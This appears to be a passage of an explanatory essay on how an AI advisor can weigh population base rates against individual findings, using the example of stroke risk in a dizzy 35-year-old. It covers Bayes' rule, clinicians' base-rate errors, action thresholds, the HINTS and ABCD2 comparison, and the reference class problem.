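# How AI systems should weigh population base rates against strong individual evidence

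## Base rates, evidence and how one revises the other

A base rate is how common a condition is in a group of people. Anyone who gives advice about one person starts from some base rate, knowingly or not, and then considers facts about that person, which can suggest the opposite conclusion. For example, a 35-year-old comes to an emergency department with dizziness that began suddenly and has not let up. Dizziness usually comes from the inner ear or from something outside the nervous system, and only occasionally from a stroke. Strokes mostly affect older people, so the patient's age makes one even less likely. But when a doctor checks the patient's eye movements, they look the way they tend to look in stroke.

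Dizziness is common in emergency departments, but few of these patients are having a stroke. Stroke accounts for 3.2–5.5% of acute dizziness presentations, according to the review *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke*. In *Stroke prediction in patients presenting with isolated dizziness in the emergency department*, 55 of 1,239 patients (4.5%) had a stroke, and their median age was 71.5, compared with 64 for the others. Coban and Tarnutzer (2026), in *The epidemiology and clinical presentation of acute vestibular syndromes*, treat dizziness that lasts more than a day, with nausea and unsteady walking, as a separate syndrome, and its stroke rate may differ from these figures. The arithmetic below uses a made-up rate of 2 strokes per 100 dizzy 35-year-olds like this one.

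An AI advisor (an AI system, usually a language model, that advises a person or a professional about a particular case) can easily face this conflict. The patient may describe the dizziness to a chatbot, or the doctor may enter the examination findings and ask for a second opinion. Either way, the advisor knows that young dizzy people rarely have strokes, but it also has one fact that fits this pattern badly. It has to decide whether to reassure or push for a scan.

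### Bayes' rule in odds form

The base rate serves as the *prior*, the probability before any evidence about the case. The *posterior* is the probability after counting that evidence. The evidence comes from a test, which here includes scans, symptoms and answers to questions. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. *The First Positive* (2000), a paper for doctors on reading a positive result, gives the prior, the sensitivity and the specificity as the three estimates they need.

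The *likelihood ratio* combines sensitivity and specificity into one measure of the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of a finding if the condition is present divided by its probability if the condition is absent. For a positive result, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. A test that flags 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy has a positive likelihood ratio of 10. For a negative result, the ratio is the share of the sick whom the test misses divided by the share of the healthy whom it clears, which here is 10% over 91%, or about 0.11. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is equally likely whether or not the condition is present, so it carries no information about the condition.

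Bayes' rule, the 18th-century theorem for revising a probability, is simplest in odds. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The probability that a person has the condition and shows the finding is the prior times the sensitivity. The probability that a person lacks the condition but shows the finding is one minus the prior, times the false-positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the rule that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-positive rate.

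Suppose the eye-movement finding has a likelihood ratio of 10 (also an invented figure). The odds of stroke rise from 1:49 to 10:49. The patient probably isn't having a stroke, but the probability has risen from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6 (17%). Whether that justifies a scan depends on the downsides of scanning and the harm of missing a stroke, which are not part of the rule.

Most people find the same calculation easier when it uses counts of people. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a paper on teaching doctors to read test results, uses the example of breast screening, with a prior of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the mammogram flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 women who don't have cancer. So 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 9%. Multiplying the prior odds of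 10 to 990 by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of 100 to 990, which is also about 9%.

A much stronger test can still leave a low posterior if the prior is low enough. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, the psychologist Gigerenzer describes doing such a calculation while driving to an HIV test required for a green card application. About 0.02% of German men had the virus. The test caught 99% of infections and gave a false alarm in 0.5% of healthy men, a likelihood ratio of 198. Yet out of 10,000 men, 2 test positive because they have the virus and about 50 test positive without it, so a man who tests positive has about a 4% chance of being infected.

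### When the finding swamps the prior

Of the two ways to get this wrong, psychologists have studied *base-rate neglect* far more. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and had no interest in politics.

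The design doesn't require knowing how much an interest in mathematical puzzles reveals about a man's job, because the likelihood ratio of a sketch is the same for both groups and cancels out when their odds are compared. The odds in the second group should therefore be about 5.4 times the odds in the first (70/30 divided by 30/70). The average estimates were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2.

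The participants understood the prior. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man without giving a sketch of him, the typical answers were 70% and 30%, which were correct. They also described Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked, in a sketch written to give no hint of his profession. The likelihood ratio of that sketch is 1, so the answers should have stayed at 70% and 30%. Instead, people dropped the prior when given this uninformative sketch, and the median answer was 50% in both groups.

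Doctors make a similar mistake with test results. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. Testing 1,000 people would give about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians got this right and 45% said 95%. In a 2014 repeat, reported in Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students answered correctly. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners a version of the question for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, and the median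 answer was still 95%.

Here 95% is the specificity, the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The doctors who answered 95% had apparently confused this with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, found much the same confusion over mammograms. The woman in Eddy's problem had a 1% risk of breast cancer before the test, which had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* calculates her chance of having cancer after a positive result as 7.7%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* reports that 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%. The sample was informal and not random, but the result is so lopsided that this hardly matters.

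### How general is the neglect?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed this literature and concluded that psychologists had overstated its findings. On Koehler's reading, people almost always use base rates, but how much depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned the rates from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the rates are reliable and more informative than the facts of the case. Even the experiment with engineers and lawyers shows some use of base rates, since the gap between 50% and 55% is small but statistically significant. Koehler also objected to treating departures from Bayes' rule as errors. Real base rates are ambiguous and unstable, and experimenters often haven't checked that the rule's assumptions hold or asked what participants were trying to achieve.

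The evidence on wording mostly supports Koehler. Johnson and Tubau report that when Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Casscells question as counts of people, 72% of their subjects got it right. *Bayesian reasoning in residents’ preliminary diagnoses* makes the related criticism that most of these experiments resemble algebra word problems rather than real encounters with patients.

Removing the algebra helps people use base rates, but only up to a point. *Physician and nonphysician estimates of positive predictive value* asked general practitioners to estimate the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram, without giving them accuracy figures. They did this for routine screening, where cancer is rare, and for diagnosis, where a doctor already has some reason to look. The chance should be much higher in diagnosis, and 88% of the practitioners rated it higher. But they put the difference at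 27 percentage points on average, when it was really 55 or more. The claim that people ignore base rates is therefore too strong, though these doctors gave them only about half the effect they should have had. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler in the same journal, took a similar middle position: it accepted much of the critique but defended the Bayesian standard as useful.

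Much of what looks like base-rate neglect may come from a wrong prior. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate the probability of disease both before and after a test. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk of breast cancer, the median estimate was 5% before a mammogram, when the evidence supports 0.2–0.3%, and 50% after a positive one, when the correct range is 3–9%. The updating was somewhat too strong, but most of the error came from the prior. The likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram in that study is 13 to 33, so anyone who starts at 5% and applies it correctly ends up between 41% and 63%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found an even less accurate prior, a median of 10% where the evidence supported 0.2%.

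### When the prior swamps the finding

The opposite error is to stay too close to the prior. Psychologists call it *conservatism*, and the standard demonstration, from Ward Edwards in the 1960s, uses poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue one divides them by the same factor. The four extra reds therefore turn even odds into about 30 to 1, or a 97% probability. Most people estimate about 70%.

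Shavit (2026) points out in *Two base rates, two weights* that this pattern alone can't show whether people give the prior too much weight or the evidence too little. The difference hardly matters to a patient, because the estimate is wrong by the same amount either way.

Morgan and colleagues found this error too, in the same practitioners. After a negative mammogram, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, the same as before the test. The result should have cut the odds to between a quarter and a twentieth of what they were. The same practitioners treated a positive exercise stress test for heart disease as if it had a likelihood ratio of 21, when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. Advice to "pay more attention to base rates" would therefore help with the stress test but not with the mammogram, where the practitioners had ignored the test result.

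With the dizzy patient, the second error is to rule out a stroke because the patient is 35. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* lists as a mistake the assumption that acute vertigo in younger patients is rarely a stroke. The assumption may be true as a base rate, but it causes harm when a doctor makes the diagnosis from it alone.

### Both numbers go into the sum

Bayes' rule uses both the prior and the likelihood ratio in every calculation, so it doesn't require the choice people often describe between going by the statistics and treating the patient as an individual. The practical question is how far the prior and the likelihood ratio should each move the estimate.

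Base rates and individual evidence both affect the estimate except at two extremes. If a finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, it leaves the prior unchanged. At the other extreme, as Kahneman and Tversky remark, one may ignore the base rate only if one expects to be infallible, which in Bayes' rule means that the finding never occurs without the condition. Language models can assume this too readily. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. The models' estimates of who was the doctor were close to those given by Bayes' rule. But in 99–100% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which would make any base rate irrelevant.

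The distinction between group information and individual information is also less sharp than it seems. The patient's age is a fact about the patient, but an advisor can build it into the prior by starting from the base rate for dizzy 35-year-olds. It can also start from the base rate for dizzy adults of all ages and treat youth as a finding with a likelihood ratio below 1. Both methods give the same posterior, but combining them counts age twice. An advisor does this if it starts from the low base rate for young people and then dismisses the eye movements because the patient is young. The mistake is easy to make in a written answer, where nobody sets out the odds.

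If the 35-year-old turns out to have had a stroke, they are both an *atypical patient* and a *tail case*. An atypical patient has a disease but lacks its usual symptoms or is outside the group it usually affects. A tail case is rare in the population the advisor serves, so the usual answer is wrong for it. The two often coincide, but on a stroke ward the same 35-year-old would still be an atypical patient and no longer a tail case, because "stroke" is the usual answer there. Tail cases make average accuracy a poor guide to an advisor's quality. On the made-up figure of 2%, an AI advisor that ruled out stroke for every such 35-year-old would miss every stroke and still be right 98 times in 100.

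## How strong evidence must be before a base rate gives way

For a dizzy patient, a needless scan wastes money and an afternoon, but a missed stroke can kill. So an advisor can think a patient probably isn't having a stroke and still be right to recommend a scan. The evidence only has to raise the probability of a stroke above the *action threshold*, the point at which testing, treating or sending someone to hospital becomes worthwhile.

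### Deriving the threshold

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Call B the benefit of acting on someone who is ill, compared with doing nothing, and C the harm of acting on someone who is healthy. If the probability of illness is p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

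posterior odds > C/B

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as a probability, which is 1/(1 + B/C) in these symbols. If the benefit of scanning a stroke patient is 49 times the harm of scanning a healthy one, the threshold is 2%. A doctor with that threshold accepts up to 49 needless scans to find one more stroke.

Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so dividing by the prior odds gives the strength of evidence that an advisor needs:

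required likelihood ratio = (C/B) ÷ prior odds

Suppose a disease has a base rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If a scan is justified once the probability reaches 2% (odds of 1 to 49), a likelihood ratio of 99/49, or about 2, is enough. If a dangerous treatment is justified only at 50% (even odds), it takes a likelihood ratio of 99. The same weak finding can therefore justify the scan but fall far short of justifying the treatment.

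| Base rate | Threshold 2% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 11 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 3 |

A required ratio below 1 means the base rate is already above the threshold. The advisor should then act by default and hold back only if reassuring evidence justifies it. With a base rate of 5% and a threshold of 2%, for example, only a finding with a likelihood ratio below 0.39 would justify skipping the scan.

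Thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment, relative to the harms of the disease, doubles the threshold. Base rates don't include the patient's values, so an AI advisor has to ask about them or assume them. Most people couldn't put a number on C/B, but even a rough idea helps when the required ratio can range from 2 to 99.

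### An eye examination against a risk score

Dizziness allows an unusually direct comparison between evidence about the individual and evidence that is mostly about the individual's group. HINTS (head impulse, nystagmus, test of skew) is a bedside eye examination that takes about two minutes. In the head impulse test, the examiner quickly turns the patient's head while the patient stares at a fixed point. If the inner ear is at fault, the eyes usually slip off the target and jump back. If they stay on target in both directions, the ear's reflex is working, and the cause is probably in the brain. The examiner also checks whether nystagmus, an involuntary jerking of the eyes, changes direction with the patient's gaze, and whether the eyes are vertically misaligned. Any one of these three signs is a warning that the cause may be in the brain.

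The ABCD2 score takes much less skill to use. Patients get one point each for being 60 or over, for high blood pressure and for diabetes, up to two for weakness or speech trouble, and up to two for how long the symptoms last. A score of four or more out of seven is a warning. A 35-year-old who has been dizzy for hours, with no weakness or speech trouble, reaches four only with both high blood pressure and diabetes. A 60-year-old with the same symptoms needs only one of those conditions. For patients like these, the score mostly reflects whether they belong to a high-risk group.

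*HINTS Outperforms ABCD2 to Screen for Stroke in Acute Continuous Vertigo* (Newman-Toker, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods in 190 patients with acute vestibular syndrome (lasting dizziness with nausea and unsteady walking) at a hospital in Illinois. Nearly all the patients had an MRI scan. HINTS had a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of 84.4% for stroke, against 61.1% and 62.3% for ABCD2. A warning from HINTS had a likelihood ratio of 6.19 and an all-clear had one of 0.04, against 1.62 and 0.62 for ABCD2.

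If the prior probability of stroke is 5%, a positive HINTS result raises it to about 25% and a negative result lowers it to 0.2%. A high ABCD2 score raises it only to about 8%, and a low score lowers it only to about 3%. A doctor using ABCD2 who orders a scan when the probability of stroke is above 2% would therefore scan everyone, and one who scans only above 10% would scan nobody. The score can change the decision only if the doctor's threshold is between 3% and 8%.

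The 5% prior suits dizzy emergency patients in general, but HINTS is only for those with acute vestibular syndrome. About 25% of these patients have had a stroke, according to *HINTS+ to diagnose AICA stroke*. From a 25% prior, a positive HINTS result raises the probability of stroke to 67%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. ABCD2 raises it only to 35% or lowers it to 17%.

### How far to trust the comparison

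The study's design probably made HINTS look better than it is. Two neuro-ophthalmologists, specialists in how the brain controls vision and eye movements, did all the examinations. Only people with at least one risk factor for stroke could take part, and 59.5% of them were having a stroke. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* points out that the researcher who took the ABCD2 data from patients' charts wasn't blinded, and that nobody checked how often different examiners would agree. It also questions the choice of ABCD2, which was designed to predict strokes after a "mini-stroke", not to find the cause of dizziness. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a risk factor may have made ABCD2 less able to distinguish between patients.

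Results were less one-sided in *Differentiating central from peripheral causes of acute vertigo in an emergency setting* (2021), a later comparison in which emergency doctors trained in HINTS examined 300 patients with vertigo or unsteadiness. Positive results on HINTS and ABCD2 were about equally informative, with likelihood ratios of 2.96 and 3.04 for a cause in the brain. HINTS was far better at ruling out such a cause, with a likelihood ratio of 0.04 for a negative result, against 0.56 for ABCD2.

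The examiner's skill matters a great deal. Cohn (2025), in *HINTS and the Sudbury Score for Vertigo*, compares pooled results for neurologists and neuro-ophthalmologists with those from a single study of neurologists and emergency doctors who received no specific training. Cochrane's *Head impulse, nystagmus, and test of skew (HINTS) examination*, a 2023 review, pools 12 studies of the standard examination, with 1,890 patients. The table gives likelihood ratios for any cause in the brain, not just stroke, and the probability each produces from a 5% prior.

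| Who did the examination | Ratio for a warning | Ratio for an all-clear | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neuro-ophthalmologists (Newman-Toker and colleagues) | 63.9 | 0.03 | 77% or 0.2% |
| Neurologists and neuro-ophthalmologists, pooled (Cohn) | 18.6 | 0.03 | 49% or 0.2% |
| Various clinicians, pooled (Cochrane) | 7.2 | 0.07 | 27% or 0.4% |
| Emergency doctors after training (the 2021 study) | 2.96 | 0.04 | 13% or 0.2% |
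| Mixed group without specific training (Cohn) | 1.48 | 0.38 | 7% or 2% |

The studies also differ in their patients, so training can't explain the whole spread. But a HINTS warning from clinicians without training was about as weak as an ABCD2 warning in 2013 (1.48 against 1.47), though a HINTS all-clear was still stronger evidence than an ABCD2 one (0.38 against 0.69). Cochrane concludes that HINTS has good sensitivity (94.0%) and reasonable specificity (86.9%) when trained clinicians perform it, but rates the evidence as low-certainty. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 82%, which would mean missing almost one case in five.

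Clinicians trained in HINTS are in short supply. Edlow, Carpenter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for reasonable and appropriate care in the emergency department 3 (GRACE-3)*, recommend HINTS for those trained in it but judge it inaccurate in routine use by emergency clinicians without special training. Klein, Seifert and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Circulation Stroke in Patients With Dizziness*, cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than 30% of emergency physicians routinely used it. Many who do use it choose the wrong patients. Cohn describes an Ontario hospital where emergency doctors used HINTS on 450 patients over four years, only 15 of whom were suitable. Unsuitable patients include people whose eyes aren't jerking or whose dizziness comes in episodes and has stopped for the moment (*Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient*).

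An AI advisor that finds "HINTS suggests stroke" in a doctor's notes needs to find out who did the examination and whether the patient was still dizzy at the time, because the likelihood ratio depends on both.

### Strong evidence and vivid evidence

Striking evidence can be almost worthless. In a teaching case that Cohn presents, a 58-year-old man at dinner feels the room suddenly spin violently and remarks that he hasn't felt like this since college. The sudden onset does little to identify the cause. His inability to stand or walk unaided, which the case mentions in half a sentence, is better evidence of a stroke.

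Tissot van Patot, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Sudbury Vertigo Risk Score*, make it possible to check this. They went through the charts of 4,559 dizzy patients at three Canadian emergency departments, 104 of whom (2.3%) had a stroke or another serious cause. Their counts give these likelihood ratios:

| Finding | Serious cause | No serious cause | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a serious cause |
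|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt onset | 61.5% | 55.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% |
| Headache | 33.7% | 24.4% | 1.4 | 3.1% |
| Vomiting | 33.7% | 19.9% | 1.7 | 3.8% |
| Can't walk unaided | 44.2% | 12.3% | 3.6 | 7.7% |
| Slurred speech | 21.2% | 1.1% | 18 | 30% |
| Weakness | 30.8% | 1.4% | 22 | 34% |

Abrupt onset is common in serious cases, but it's nearly as common in other cases. People tend to ask whether a fact fits the diagnosis, but they should also ask how often it occurs in people without the condition. The ratios for weakness and slurred speech may be somewhat too high, because a doctor who already suspects a stroke is likely to look harder for both and record them.

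Even the patient's choice of words can mislead. Edlow and colleagues reject the decades-old practice of first asking what a patient means by "dizzy", because the descriptions don't reliably predict the cause and patients often change them within minutes. The practice assumed that spinning, lightheadedness and imbalance had different causes. The guideline relies instead on how long the dizziness lasts and what triggers it. Unreliable descriptions are a problem for a chatbot, which may have nothing else to go on.

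Eye movements also show that vivid evidence can be weak. *Diagnostic accuracy of the physical examination in emergency department patients* (2023) pools studies of single signs. Spontaneous jerking of the eyes (nystagmus) is alarming to watch, but its sensitivity of 52.3% and specificity of 42.0% give a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it barely changes the probability of a cause in the brain. This estimate is imprecise, and in the Canadian charts nystagmus of any kind had a ratio of about 3. If the jerking is vertical or changes direction, the ratio is about 34. Strong evidence can also look unremarkable. In the head impulse test, normal eye movements are the worrying result, though an untrained observer would take them as good news.

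### Counting the same evidence twice

ABCD2 makes it easy to count age twice. Suppose the prior is 2%, as in the made-up example, and the 35-year-old scores below 4. Multiplying the odds by 0.62 gives a probability of about 1.2%. But the score is low partly because the patient is under 60, which the 2% prior already reflects.

The correct likelihood ratio compares 35-year-olds who are having a stroke with other dizzy 35-year-olds. Newman-Toker and colleagues don't report it, but their data set a lower limit. ABCD2 picked up only 17.6% of the strokes in patients under 50, so the other 82.4% of those stroke patients had low scores. Even if every young patient without a stroke also had a low score, the likelihood ratio for a low score would be 0.82 and the posterior about 1.7%, so neither can be lower than that. This limit is rough because the percentages imply only 17 young stroke patients.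 The error is small here, but it makes young patients look safer than they are, and their prior is already reassuring.

Scores that report a probability can lead to a different mistake: counting the same information twice. The Sudbury Vertigo Risk Score, which Tissot van Patot and colleagues were testing, adds points for age over 65, male sex, diabetes, high blood pressure and neurological signs, and subtracts five if the doctor has diagnosed a common inner-ear disorder. In their patients, a score above 8 meant a 16.7% risk of a serious cause. That figure is a posterior that already includes the base rate at those three hospitals. An advisor that combines it with a base rate as if it were new evidence counts the base rate twice, and one that lowers it because the patient is young counts age twice.

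Overlapping symptoms cause the same problem. In the Canadian charts, ataxia (poor coordination) has a likelihood ratio of 4.9, and being unable to walk unaided has one of 3.6. Multiplying them gives about 17, but poor coordination is a common reason for being unable to walk. If everyone who couldn't walk unaided also had ataxia, the combined ratio would be only 3.6, because the ataxia would add nothing. The remedy is to estimate the findings' combined effect in the same patients. Kerber, Meurer and colleagues (2015) did this in *Stroke risk stratification in acute dizziness presentations*, using ABCD2, a general neurological examination and an eye examination. None of the 86 patients in their model's low-risk group had a stroke, compared with 9 of 94 in the middle group and 20 of 92 in the high-risk group. ABCD2 can evidently be useful as part of a model.

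Djulbegovic and colleagues describe another kind of double counting, in which the harm of an outcome enters both the probability and the threshold. This happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot. An advisor might make a similar mistake in ordinary advice by reporting a 10% risk of stroke, to be cautious, when its best estimate is 3%. It would then compare the 10% with a threshold that is already low because strokes are so harmful. The advisor should account for the harm only in the threshold and use its best estimate as the probability.

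### When one more question beats a verdict

Often the best response is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their idea to testing by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change whether the doctor treats.

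If a test is free and carries no risk, its likelihood ratios and the action threshold determine the lowest and highest priors for which it is worth doing. A positive result must be able to raise the probability above the threshold, and a negative result must be able to lower it below. With a threshold of 10% and the 2013 figures for stroke, HINTS is worth doing for priors from just under 2% to a little over 70%. For ABCD2 the range is only about 6% to 15%. Any cost or risk from the test narrows the range.

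Suppose that 50 of 1,000 dizzy patients for whom HINTS is suitable are having strokes, and that a missed stroke does 9 units of harm and a needless scan does 1. The threshold for scanning is then a 10% probability of stroke. Without more information, each patient's probability is 5%, so nobody gets a scan, and the 50 missed strokes do 450 units of harm. HINTS would find about 48 of the strokes and flag 148 people who weren't having one, for a total of about 164 units. ABCD2 would find 31 and flag 358 people needlessly, for a total of about 533. Acting on ABCD2 would therefore do more harm than ignoring it, even though its warnings raise the probability of a stroke.

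The further information can be very easy to get. Newman-Toker and colleagues added a hearing check to HINTS. The examiner rubbed their fingers beside each ear and asked whether any hearing loss was new. This caught three of the four strokes that the eye examination had missed, and raised the sensitivity to 99.1%. Doctors traditionally took hearing loss as a sign of a harmless ear problem, so an advisor trained on older textbooks could wrongly treat it as evidence against a stroke. A chatbot can't examine anyone's eyes, but it can ask about hearing, slurred speech, weakness and walking.

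An expensive test isn't always decisive. In the 2013 study, the first MRI missed 15 of 105 strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, and all but one of those scans took place within 48 hours of the first symptoms. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a clear early scan a likelihood ratio of 0.218. If a HINTS warning has raised the probability of stroke from 5% to 25%, a clear scan lowers it only to about 7%, still above the original 5%, assuming the two tests err independently. The researchers advise close follow-up and another scan three to seven days later.

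Simple threshold models may recommend too few tests. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, attributes this to the assumption that every test result is either positive or negative. Many tests give a range of results, and the best cut-off depends on the prior. The choice of cut-off can also greatly affect how strong the evidence is. For example, an ABCD2 score of 4 or more had a likelihood ratio of 1.62, while a score of 5 or more had one of 4.77. Few patients scored 5 or more, however, and that estimate is very uncertain.

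### Would a low threshold flood hospitals with false alarms?

A 2% threshold seems likely to overcrowd emergency departments. According to figures cited by Tissot van Patot and colleagues, about 35% of dizzy patients already get a head CT, and 98% of those scans show nothing abnormal. *Leadership Perceptions, Educational Struggles and Barriers, and Effective Modalities for Teaching Vertigo* cites an estimate that inappropriate CT scans for dizziness waste over $1 billion a year in the United States. CT also detects only about 42% of strokes in the back of the brain, where strokes that cause dizziness usually occur.

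Klein and colleagues give the best evidence for the objection. Among 77,315 patients whom emergency departments sent home after a visit for dizziness, only 0.12% went into hospital with a stroke in the next 30 days. More than half of these strokes were in the front part of the brain's circulation, so they may have been unrelated to the dizziness. At a prior of 0.12%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 17 to reach even a 2% threshold, and a HINTS warning had a ratio of only 6.19 for stroke. HINTS doesn't suit all these patients, but if it did and doctors scanned everyone it flagged, they would do about 12,000 needless scans to find some 90 strokes.

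The objection is therefore right about mass scanning, but the formula gives the same answer. A low threshold leads to too many scans only when doctors apply it to weak evidence or leave something out of C. Among the 1,000 imaginary patients, HINTS produced three false alarms for each stroke it found, and ABCD2 produced nearly twelve. C should include the harm to other patients who wait longer for the scanner, so the threshold should rise when a hospital is full. A chatbot that sends people to hospital should count that harm too.

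Some false alarms are also useful because they identify patients with a different illness. In the 2013 study, HINTS wrongly flagged 12 patients for stroke, but 11 of them had another problem in the brain, including six with multiple sclerosis.

Using an explicit threshold can even lead to fewer scans than following doctors' usual instincts. In surveys that Tissot van Patot and colleagues cite, emergency doctors wanted a tool that misses fewer than 1% of serious cases. HINTS missed 3.5% of strokes even when specialists performed it, so it would not meet that standard. Unlike a fixed miss rate, a threshold also limits how many needless scans are acceptable to avoid one more miss.

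Reliable negative results also reduce the number of scans. *Risk of acute brain lesions in dizzy patients* (2020) found no new brain lesions in patients with acute vestibular syndrome and a reassuring HINTS result, and it recommends not scanning such patients. The Sudbury score, with a cut-off of 5, flagged every serious case in the Canadian charts. Scanning only the patients it flagged would have required about 1,480 CT scans instead of the 1,678 that doctors ordered.

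That perfect record calls for some caution. Cohn objects that the score gives the most points to diagnoses and signs that would convince most doctors anyway. Also, only 5.5% of the patients had an MRI, so the study would have counted someone as healthy if they went home with a small stroke and never came back.

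## Choosing the group whose base rate applies

An emergency patient with acute vestibular syndrome is in a group with a 25% stroke rate, but also in the wider group of dizzy patients, where the rate is 5%. Starting from 25% instead of 5% multiplies the odds of a stroke by about six, as much as a HINTS result suggesting stroke does.

The group an advisor takes a base rate from is called the *reference class*, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the *reference class problem*.

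### One person, many groups

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, and his doctor must decide whether to send him there. Both statistics can be true, but neither describes English people with tuberculosis, who might do better or worse than either group.

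In the 20th century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works if someone has counted English people with tuberculosis in Madeira. If nobody has, the rule can't decide between Venn's groups, because neither contains the other. It also doesn't specify how much data makes a statistic reliable.

A narrower group isn't always better. A dizzy 35-year-old may be left-handed and own a dog. If those facts don't change the rate of stroke, an advisor that counts only left-handed dog owners gains nothing and throws away most of its data.

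Reichenbach thought of probabilities as frequencies, but Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects other interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. If consistency is the only requirement on beliefs, a doctor may believe that John Smith has a 99% chance of recovering in Madeira. To rule that out, the doctor has to tie the belief to some statistic, and so has to choose a group. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain a belief about one person.

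According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual. These methods could therefore improve the average accuracy of an AI advisor with millions of users without settling which group's base rate applies to any one of them.

### Narrow groups and small samples

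Each relevant fact used to define the group makes its members more like the person, but also leaves fewer people to count. In *High prevalence of malaria in a non-endemic setting among febrile episodes*, for example, Garcia-Ruiz de Morales, Morcate and colleagues (2021) reviewed 328 patients whom doctors at a hospital near Madrid had tested for malaria, and found that 108 (33%) had it. The rate was 39% among immigrants and their families who had been visiting friends and relatives abroad, 30% among visitors to Spain from countries with malaria, and 8% among ordinary travellers.

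Reichenbach's rule seems to favour the 8% for a Spanish tourist who comes home ill, but that figure comes from 2 cases among 25 people. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 25%, and one more case among the 25 would have raised it to 12%.

A common compromise is *partial pooling*, which moves a small group's rate towards the rate of a larger group. The smaller the sample, the further it moves. A simple version treats the larger group's rate as if it came from *m* extra patients:

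estimate = (cases in the small group + *m* × rate in the larger group) ÷ (patients in the small group + *m*)

If *m* is 25, the estimate for the ordinary travellers is (2 + 25 × 0.33) ÷ 50, or about 20%. With 20 cases among 250 travellers, the raw rate would still be 8%, but the estimate would be about 10%, because the larger sample is more reliable. The rate for people visiting friends and relatives, which comes from 176 patients, falls only from 39% to 38%.

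The right *m* depends on how much the true rates of groups like these differ. If they are usually close together, an unusual rate in a small sample is probably luck, and *m* should be large. In the standard version of the method, *m* equals *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² − 1, where *p* is the overall rate and *s* is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. An *m* of 25 corresponds to an *s* of about 9 percentage points. If *s* were 15 points, *m* would be about 9 and the estimate for the travellers would be about 15%.

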